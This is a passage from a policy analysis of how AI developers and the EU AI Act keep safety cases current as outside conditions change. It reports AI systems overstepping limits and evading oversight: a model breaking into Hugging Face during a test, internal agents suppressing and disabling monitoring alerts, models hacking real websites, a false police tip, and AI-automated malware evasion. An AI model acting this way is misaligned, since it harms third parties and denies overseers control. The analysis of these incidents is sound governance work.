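| Second | 4% | 3 points | 2 points |
| Third | 6% | 5 points | 2 points |
| Fourth | 8% | 7 points | 2 points |

The second model reaches the threshold when measured against the fixed baseline, but no model ever reaches it when measured against the moving baseline, even though the novice's chance of success has grown eightfold.

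Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons needs a fixed date for a similar reason. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model for work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. Without that note, the threshold would be useless once one model could replace the specialists, because a team could already use that model and a newer one would appear to add nothing.

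But a fixed baseline also hides changes in the outside world. If a rival releases an open-weight model that also gives novices an 8% chance of success, the fourth model's gain over the tools of 2021 is still seven percentage points, even though withdrawing it would now do little to stop an attacker who can download the rival's model. The gain also stays the same however many people try, although seven points means 14 additional successes with 200 attackers and 42 with 600.

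Once a model has crossed a threshold, the comparison gives no further warning. The second, third and fourth models in the table are in the same category and would stay there even if the number of attackers changed. A developer that relied only on the threshold would have no reason to monitor outside conditions after the second model.

OpenAI uses the 2021 comparison to help decide whether a model needs the stronger safeguards, but when its Safety Advisory Group judges whether those safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the models that other companies have deployed by then. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Judging whether safeguards are sufficient and whether absolute risk is significant requires current information about the world, and the frameworks give the least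 detail about these judgments.

A fixed baseline also becomes harder to measure against over time. Testers in 2026 can keep a comparison group away from AI tools during an experiment, but they cannot remove what its members have already learned from chatbots. The group may then do better than novices in 2021 would have, which would make the model's help look smaller than it is.

The companies also use past rates of progress to judge how far AI is speeding up AI research. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold includes a model that makes possible a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to progress between 2018 and 2024. In Version 3.4, which names no years, the threshold is a doubling compared with both the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained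 progress it has observed without such help. Anthropic would not consider this threshold crossed if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown with other causes. An outside event such as a chip shortage could therefore delay the crossing even while AI did more and more of the research.

### What a developer sees before anyone else

Developers have a large advantage in monitoring because they can see how people misuse their products. A security firm may find malicious software on a victim's computer, but it will not usually see the instructions the attacker gave an AI model while writing it.

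Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group with apparent links to the Russian state used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rewrite it until it escaped detection. Defenders could see that the malware kept changing, while Anthropic could also see that the work was largely automated and that people stepped in mainly to refine it.

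One of the report's conclusions bears on the premise that attacks take scarce skill and money. Anthropic found that a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator had each sustained campaigns against multiple victims. It judged that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. If that is right, Anthropic and other developers should review any safety case that still assumes attackers need that much skill.

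Anthropic chose the most notable cases and warns that they are not typical, so they cannot show how common such attacks have become. The company can describe only the misuse it detected. In one case criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks, so their requests came through a legitimate customer's account. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Its safeguards may explain that, but attackers may also have used other companies' models for the tasks those safeguards block.

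A developer is also the first to learn about its own unreleased models. OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had. A model reaches this threshold if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A rival whose safety case assumed that no such model existed could not have checked that assumption without OpenAI's help.

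A developer may be able to look first and still not do so. In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, which takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

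Anthropic's policy gives threat intelligence a continuing role in assessing jailbreaks, but it does not specify what should happen to a Risk Report when the same investigators find that attackers need less skill. Anthropic says it used the cases to strengthen its safeguards and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate, so part of the response came well before September. But changing the safeguards addresses the particular attack, and somebody still has to check whether the safety case's estimate of attackers' skill is out of date.

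## What could make a developer slow to report that a premise has failed?

A developer that reports a failed premise may have to restrict its product and may provide evidence to people who want to sue it. Company policies, a safety failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, and recent legal action against developers suggest that these pressures are real. There is much less evidence that any developer has held back a finding because of them.

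### Clauses that permit weaker safeguards

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer weigh its own model's risk against the risk that rivals' models already pose. OpenAI has one in section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework. It covers the case in which another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and lacks safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the risk of severe harm for everyone and limit how far its own safeguards can reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, but only if:

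- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The third condition sets a low floor when one rival is very careless. In the earlier example, attackers needed 40 hours to get past the safeguards of four developers and two hours at a fifth. If all four had OpenAI's clause, the third condition would let each of them weaken its safeguards until attackers needed just over two hours. The first condition is the stronger constraint, but each developer could argue that attackers already use the fifth model and that weakening its own safeguards would add little risk, and each would judge that argument itself.

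Lowering safeguards on these grounds adds a new external premise to the safety case, which is that the rival is still careless. OpenAI would have to keep checking the rival's safeguards to make sure its own remain stronger, but the clause sets no interval for these checks.

Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for an argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from systems like its own is high across the industry, and relies partly on such an argument to go ahead anyway, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the assessment. The report must also describe any benefits of continuing and what Anthropic did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the Board and the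 Trust must also approve the report.

Anthropic has broadened its exceptions for competition. Williams and Freund trace the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the research organization GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of its policy required only that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised a lower level of future safeguards by default, and stronger ones if its rivals also adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

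The EU's AI Office wants companies to use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. It took this position at a meeting with Code of Practice signatories on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, which gives no examples of such circumstances or safeguards. This seems to rule out routine use, but it is unclear whether a single careless rival would count as an exceptional circumstance.

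### What a developer gains by watching its rivals

What a developer learns about its rivals can also oblige it to adopt stricter safeguards. Appendix A of Anthropic's policy commits the company to delaying a highly capable model in some circumstances and matching its competitors' precautions in others. A developer therefore has more to gain from finding that a rival's precautions are weak than from finding that they are strong.

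Suppose, with invented figures, that investigating a rival costs a developer $1 million. A finding that justifies looser safeguards saves the developer $4 million, and a finding that calls for stricter ones costs it $4 million. If each investigation has a 50% chance of success, the developer will on average gain $1 million by looking for weak rivals and lose $3 million by looking for strong ones.

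The developer could also bias its conclusions without falsifying anything. Suppose it tests whether a rival's safeguards are weaker or stronger than its own, and the test is right 80% of the time. The developer accepts a "weaker" result immediately, but acts on a "stronger" result only if a second test agrees.

| The rival's safeguards are really | Developer concludes "weaker" at once | Developer confirms "stronger" | Two tests disagree, no action |
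|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| Weaker | 80% | 4% | 16% |

The developer would wrongly loosen its safeguards in 20% of cases where the rival was stronger, but would wrongly tighten them in only 4% of cases where the rival was weaker. OpenAI guards against wrongly loosening its safeguards by requiring rigorous confirmation first.

Anthropic's commitments to delay take effect only when it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, but one of them ends if Anthropic simply stops believing that it has a lead. The commitments therefore leave Anthropic free to proceed when the evidence is poor, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

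These are inferences from the wording of the policies. Neither company's policy describes how its staff investigate rivals, so the policies cannot show whether the staff look harder for one kind of finding than for another.

### The argument that restraint alone can backfire

In the introduction to its policy, Anthropic argues for taking competitors into account. It says the total risk depends on every company that develops frontier models. If one company pauses to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The world could then be less safe than if that company had continued. Anthropic writes that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

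For this reason, Anthropic now presents its stricter safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It believes the best way to implement them is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

Withdrawing a model can increase or reduce total harm, depending on how attackers respond. Suppose a developer withdraws a model that accounts for $10 million of the $100 million in total expected yearly harm. Some of the attackers who used it move to a rival's model that makes them twice as likely to succeed, and the rest give up. If 80% move, they cause $16 million of harm and the total rises to $106 million. If 30% move, they cause $6 million and the total falls to $96 million. In this example, withdrawal reduces harm as long as fewer than half of the attackers move.

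The defence therefore itself depends on external premises about how readily attackers switch and how weak the alternatives are, and a developer that relies on it needs to monitor both. The calculation also leaves out the lost safety research, which is much harder to estimate. It applies only to misuse. If a developer cancels a dangerous test of its own model, there are no attackers to move elsewhere, though a rival might still run a similar test.

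Anthropic's second reason for changing its policy, as Williams and Freund explain it, was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher capability threshold, because reaching one would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic in effect acknowledged the conflict of interest that the epidemic model predicted. This is evidence of the incentive, but Williams and Freund do not report that Anthropic ever delayed a declaration because of it.

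Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the new policy but became more positive. They think the collective action problem is real and largely agree with Anthropic's justification. In their view, the company had three options. It could keep its commitment to pause, and fall behind as a result. It could keep the commitment but invoke the exception for competitors, which would encourage it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep.

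Their objection to the second option also applies to OpenAI's clause, though the duty to acknowledge any change would at least let outsiders challenge OpenAI's reasoning.

They also criticize the new policy, arguing that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious. A report in which Anthropic admits high risk while defending deployment, they say, will attract less attention. They add that other companies may weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return, and that if the main problem is collective action, Anthropic's argument implies that it should push harder for regulation.

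Williams and Freund are also concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, while its policy requires independent review only under narrow conditions. Anthropic answers that no well-established organizations exist to do broader reviews. Williams and Freund reply that it could help create them by committing to work with them. The first Risk Report did receive one outside check. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the conclusion inadequately supported.

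### Eleven months without biological filters

In its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers for blocking requests for help with biological weapons had not run for eleven months on any traffic through the platforms where contractors talk with its models and rate the answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026.

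About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside vendors screened the contractors, but many of the vendors had no process that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them.

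The failed premise was internal to Anthropic, which controlled the classifiers, platforms and records and could have checked it at any time. But a software setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review. Anyone checking the review system would have seen no alarms from these platforms and could have found that reassuring. An indicator in an assumption register would have the same weakness if it relied on the safeguard it was supposed to check.

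After finding the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had written on the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

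The review was weakest for the contractors' exercises, where an attacker would have been hardest to notice. Anthropic itself identified these exercises as a likely way in for an attacker, who could seek a job on them and make requests that looked like part of the work. If the 30 transcripts that staff read came from the 378 that contractors produced in the exercises, and five of the 378 were malicious, staff had about a one-in-three chance of reading at least one of the malicious ones.

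Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic had found the gap. The gap lasted eleven months, and the public learned of it about four months after it closed. That second delay was consistent with Anthropic's policy of generally reporting departures from its described safeguards in the next Risk Report. The first Risk Report came out in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, but nothing in this account suggests that Anthropic knew of the gap then. Anthropic now says that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has changed its assessment of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

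Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other, similar problems it did not know about. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), points to one that had already been found. In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and on three occasions they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review past tests.

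In April 2026, an outsider's tip led Anthropic to discover another failure on the contractor platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw that had been open for several weeks to use models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which ran without the blocking classifiers for about two weeks of that time. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but it found out only because of the tip.

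These cases make it hard to assume that a developer will notice a failed external premise unaided. However, other people can also observe external conditions. Security firms and researchers can notice a new open-weight model or attack method without access to a developer's systems, whereas few people outside Anthropic could have found the missing classifiers.

The disclosure also counts in favour of self-reporting. Anthropic published an embarrassing error, corrected its earlier rating and said it hoped to prompt other developers to check for the same fault. The Next Web found no comparable disclosure from Anthropic's rivals, which may have no such gaps, may not have looked for them, or may have chosen not to publish them. thezvi had been sceptical of Risk Reports but came to value them because Anthropic revealed a lot that it did not have to.

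Anthropic still controlled what readers saw. It had another of its models, Mythos 5, compare a draft of the report with internal records, and it published the resulting criticism. According to that review, one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic had removed an informative incident entirely. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review but had not.

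### When a developer changes the threshold

A developer can also redefine a threshold instead of declaring that a model has crossed it. In May 2026 Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, The Next Web reports, Anthropic wrote that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

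Anthropic says it made the change to track the threat it is concerned about more closely. thezvi thinks the new definition describes a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects any leading developer to adjust the threshold or otherwise get around it.

The order of events fits that expectation but does not establish why Anthropic made the change. Anthropic also published the new wording and its finding about significant help, so readers can apply the old threshold themselves. An assumption register could offer similar protection if its owner had to keep the old condition next to the new one for a time and report the result under both.

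### Whether disclosure creates legal exposure

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office argues in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

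Some of California's evidence against OpenAI comes from the company's own disclosures. OpenAI had said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later, and California cites this as a sign of "alarming gaps" in its monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two more disclosures that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, used against the company. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

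These examples support the earlier concern that a company's own findings can help a claimant. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency and of misleading the public about its safety. Publishing less would have strengthened that accusation. OpenAI also could not have kept the break-in secret, because the victim knew about it before OpenAI did. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the incident.

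Silence does not protect the rest of the industry from lawsuits either. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws on press reports of incidents at several companies, including a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

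Federal investigators can also obtain documents that a company never published. On 14 October the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which relays an anonymous source, reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic was presenting its planned share offering to investors that day, when bad news about safety could be especially expensive.

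Such demands make it less useful for a company to record a finding and keep it private. But they could encourage the company not to investigate, or not to write down its conclusions, so that it can later say it did not know. That defence has limits, because California also faults OpenAI for signs it "ignored or missed" in the weeks before the attack.

Neither lawsuit is about an external premise or shows that a developer has withheld a finding for fear of being sued. The legal incentive to report a failure depends largely on how likely it is to become public anyway. Suppose that disclosing a failed premise costs a developer $5 million in legal and commercial losses, and that concealing it costs $20 million if someone later exposes it. A developer that considered only these costs would conceal the failure if the chance of exposure were below 25%.

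The chance that concealment would be discovered is high when the evidence is a new open-weight model, which anyone can test. It is much lower when the evidence is in a developer's own logs, as when its threat investigators see unskilled attackers succeeding at work that used to require experts. Concealment would be riskier if there were a legal right to inspect those records, and a safe harbour would give legal protection to developers that disclose. Anthropic disclosed the missing classifiers even though they would also have been fairly easy to hide. Its own reporting rules, and the fact that at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, may have mattered more than the legal risk.

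## What does EU law require of providers and of the AI Office?

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce those models' large-scale risks. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which requires them to list the conditions under which their safety argument would fail and to tell the regulator when they update the argument. The regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, can demand information and test models, and the Commission can order a model off the market. But neither the Act nor the Code sets a general deadline for responding to a change outside the company.

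### From Article 55 to the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A provider is the company that places a model on the EU market, and a systemic risk is a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models and equipment against cyberattack. The duty to assess and mitigate covers external premises because it includes risks from a model's use as well as its development, and the danger from use depends partly on who is trying to misuse the model.

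Article 55 does not explain how a provider should keep an assessment current, but the Code of Practice does, in detail. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the Code, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter.

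Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Code's list of signatories, although all three have released widely used open-weight models. They would still have to meet Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that they place on the EU market, but would have to show compliance in another way. The European Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides its safety and security chapter into ten commitments, each made up of numbered measures. It notes that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

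### One failed premise, step by step

Suppose a signatory releases a model with safeguards in January, and its argument that the model is safe depends on no open-weight model giving attackers comparable help. On 2 June, another company releases an open-weight model that gives them such help.

Before the January release, the provider had to gather "model-independent information", meaning information that bears on the risk but is not tied to one model (Measure 3.1). The suggested methods include web searches, analyses of what other models on the market can do, incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. An appendix to the Code lists possible sources of systemic risk, including the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. The provider's first assessment should therefore have considered the number and skill of attackers, two of the factors in the earlier worked example.

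The provider also had to take account of relevant information from the AI Office, its Scientific Panel of independent experts, and other initiatives that the AI Office endorses for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (Measure 2.1). This duty is part of identifying risks, but under later measures the information also feeds into the provider's risk model and its estimate of harm. If the AI Office published a warning about the new open-weight model in June, the provider would have to consider it in its next full assessment.

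After release, the provider monitors its model (Measure 3.5). The monitoring has to show whether the risk might have become unacceptable and whether the provider needs to update its Model Report, the document that justifies the model's risks to the AI Office. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, and searching public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model.

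The Model Report contains a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). Suppose this provider wrote that its justification would no longer hold if an open-weight model scored within 10% of its own model on its attack-planning tests. Three weeks after the June release, its testers find that the new model scores within 5%.

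When a listed condition occurs, the provider has to repeat the full risk assessment and update the report, because this is the Code's first example of "reasonable grounds" to believe that something has materially undermined the justification (Measure 7.6). If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it has to add safeguards and, as necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Measure 4.2). It has to give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions (Measure 7.7).

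In this sequence the provider detects the change, verifies it, judges its effect and acts on it. The AI Office may learn of the change only after the provider has finished.

### A small assumption register

Measures 7.2 and 7.6 together provide much of what an assumption register would, because the provider writes down what would defeat its argument and must reassess when that happens.

| Part of a register | Closest duty in the Code | What the Code leaves open |
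|---|---|---|
| Premise | Detailed justification for accepting the risk | Whether to list each premise separately |
| Condition that calls for reassessment | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification fails | How precise a condition must be |
| Indicator | Post-market monitoring | Which measurement belongs to which condition |
| Owner | General responsibilities for systemic risk | Who watches each condition |

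The Code is stricter about capability thresholds than about these conditions. A provider must define measurable "systemic risk tiers", but the conditions in Measure 7.2 only have to be reasonably foreseeable. A provider could write that its justification would fail "if the threat landscape changes significantly", and it would be hard to say when that had happened. The 10% condition is much easier to check.

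A provider also has some reason to keep its list short and vague, since each precise condition could later force it to reassess a profitable model. The main check on this is that the AI Office sees the list. If one provider names eight conditions and another names two for a similar model, the AI Office can ask the second provider why its list is shorter.

The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for changes in the sources of risk. The margin in the earlier worked example covered growth from 200 attackers to 500. A provider that explained its margin this way would already have a precise condition to list.

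### When only the outside world changes

Signatories must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last update. Propensities are a model's tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive, and affordances include the tools and computing power it can use.

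In the example, the provider can skip its next regular update, due in July, if it has not changed the model since January, even though the open-weight model came out in June. Only the "reasonable grounds" test could then require it to reassess. That test works well here because the provider listed the right condition. If instead the number of attackers had tripled and nobody had listed that as a condition, the provider would have to rely on a more general example in Measure 7.6, which covers developments suggesting that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

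The Code is unclear about how actively a provider must look for outside developments. Under Measure 1.2, signatories continuously run quick evaluations, monitor the model on the market and take account of serious incidents. Gathering model-independent information is instead part of the full risk assessment, which a provider repeats at a regular update or when it already has grounds to believe that its justification has failed. Read literally, the Code could allow a provider with an unchanged model to wait until it hears of an outside change before searching for one.

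A broader reading seems better. Post-market monitoring has to inform the decision about whether to update the Model Report, and a provider that has named a rival's model as a condition cannot do that without looking at rivals' models. Samwald and colleagues also ask readers to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The AI Office could settle the matter in guidance.

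A provider that finds grounds for an update should complete it "within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of them, but the Code sets no specific deadline. If the provider itself changes the model, it has to finish the update before the changed version goes on the market. For serious incidents, it has to send a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

The five-business-day deadline does little to fill this gap because it starts only when the provider has "confirmed" the update, which the Code's glossary defines as having received the approvals that the provider's own procedures require. If a provider took ten weeks to reassess its model and another four to approve the report, the deadline would start only after those fourteen weeks.

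Some flexibility on timing is reasonable. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations, and a very short deadline for a full reassessment could produce the rushed work that Anthropic described under its old three-month cycle. But a provider could tell the AI Office within days that a listed condition had occurred, and send the reassessment later. The Code already uses two stages for serious incidents, an initial report and a final one. It also lets a provider send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider has sent an interim version, which has to include the conditions under which the justification would fail.

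One deadline in the Code could apply when outside conditions change. A provider can do less testing on a model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model", which is usually an earlier model that has been through the full process. The reference model loses this status if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are not acceptable, and a rise in attackers' skill could be such a ground. The provider then has six months to find another reference model or put the newer model through everything it skipped.

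An outside change can also relax a provider's duties. The commitment to protect a model against theft does not apply if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from stealing something worse than what anyone can download. The provider therefore has a commercial reason to notice a strong new open-weight model, whose release might also undermine its safety argument. The exemption does not extend to safeguards against misuse.

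### How OpenAI words these duties

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a public summary of the fuller document that OpenAI prepares under the Code. OpenAI adopts the Code's general test almost word for word, promising to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting a model's risks. It also says it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold, with input from its Safety Advisory Group and, where appropriate, outside experts.

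The framework gives three examples of what might require an update: further training materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations materially increase risk, or a serious incident occurs. These correspond to three of the Code's five examples. OpenAI leaves out the other two, the occurrence of a listed condition and developments that suggest the risk assessment is inaccurate, which are the most likely of the five to cover a purely external change.

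OpenAI introduces its list with "for example", so the omission does not exempt the company from anything, and a new open-weight model could still meet the general test. But employees often use examples to decide what counts, and an analyst who read only these three might reasonably conclude that tracking a rival's release was not part of the job.

OpenAI's exception to the six-monthly update is also somewhat wider than the Code's. OpenAI's applies to models whose capabilities have not materially changed, whereas the Code's also mentions propensities and affordances and does not include the word "materially". If OpenAI gave an existing model new tools, for example, the model's affordances would change and the Code's exception would not apply, but OpenAI might consider the capabilities unchanged and skip the update. The unredacted document that OpenAI gives the AI Office may be more precise.

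### Who is responsible inside the company

Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. A company can arrange them to suit its structure, but the Code presumes that it has complied if it follows this pattern:

| Responsibility | Who holds it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another independent body | Supervising how the company manages risk |
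| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Conducting risk assessments and checking the company's processes |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | Telling the board whether the processes are adequate |

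The division separates the people who profit from a model's success from those who assess its risks. In the example of the failed premise, the chief risk officer's staff would probably find that the open-weight model had met the listed condition. The head of product would have to restrict the guarded model if necessary. The auditor would later check whether the staff had run the tests on time, and if they had not, the board committee would ask why. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give all of them enough staff, money, computing power and access to information.

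In this measure, "monitoring" means monitoring the company's own risk processes. None of the four roles in the table explicitly includes watching attackers or rivals. A company could fill all four without assigning anyone to monitor a particular premise, which would leave the problem of many hands unsolved.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, covers all three measures on responsibility but concentrates on Measure 8.1, which the Commission considers most in need of clarification. The paper analyses the legal text, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a detailed checklist. Naming an owner for each condition in the Model Report would be a natural addition to a company's own list.

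### What the authorities can do

The authorities also have a role in tracking outside conditions, starting with which models the rules cover. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do.

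Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Suppose, with invented figures, that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. If a model takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train this year, an equally capable one would take 10²⁵ next year and about 0.33 × 10²⁵ the year after, which is well below the threshold. An open-weight model trained with that smaller amount could undermine other companies' safety cases without being presumed to pose a systemic risk.

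Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, then have at least three months to object. The Commission can designate a single model without that wait.

Another difficulty is that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. A model at the frontier in January might be well behind it by December. Its provider could then argue that the model no longer poses a *systemic* risk in the Act's sense, even though it might still help attackers just as much.

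Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel has to give its reasons, and the AI Office can then use its powers to investigate but does not have to. This procedure suits the example of the open-weight model well, but it is less suited to a general rise in the number or skill of attackers, because the panel would have to connect that rise to a particular model.

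The AI Office can request documents and information from providers (Article 91). If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can demand access to a model and evaluate it (Article 92). The Commission can then require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

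The AI Office also has an advantage over any single provider because it receives every signatory's Model Report. Suppose four providers each list the arrival of a comparable open-weight model as a condition, and one of them reports that this has happened. The AI Office could immediately ask the other three whether they have noticed. It could also publish a general warning without revealing confidential figures, and signatories would have to take it into account under Measure 2.1. The Code does not require the AI Office to compare the lists or to pass on such findings.

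### What has happened since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers' duties had already applied for a year, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The powers took effect just after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

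The Commission has since opened channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on others' models, and for confidential reports from whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel, like Anthropic's internal one, is for reporting suspected breaches. An analyst who thought a risk assessment was out of date would therefore need to argue that the company was breaking its duty to assess risk.

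On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler had found the AI Office's approach very cooperative before August and took the requests as a sign that the Office now expected companies to be ready.

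The Commission's language has also become firmer. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers needed to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall them. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

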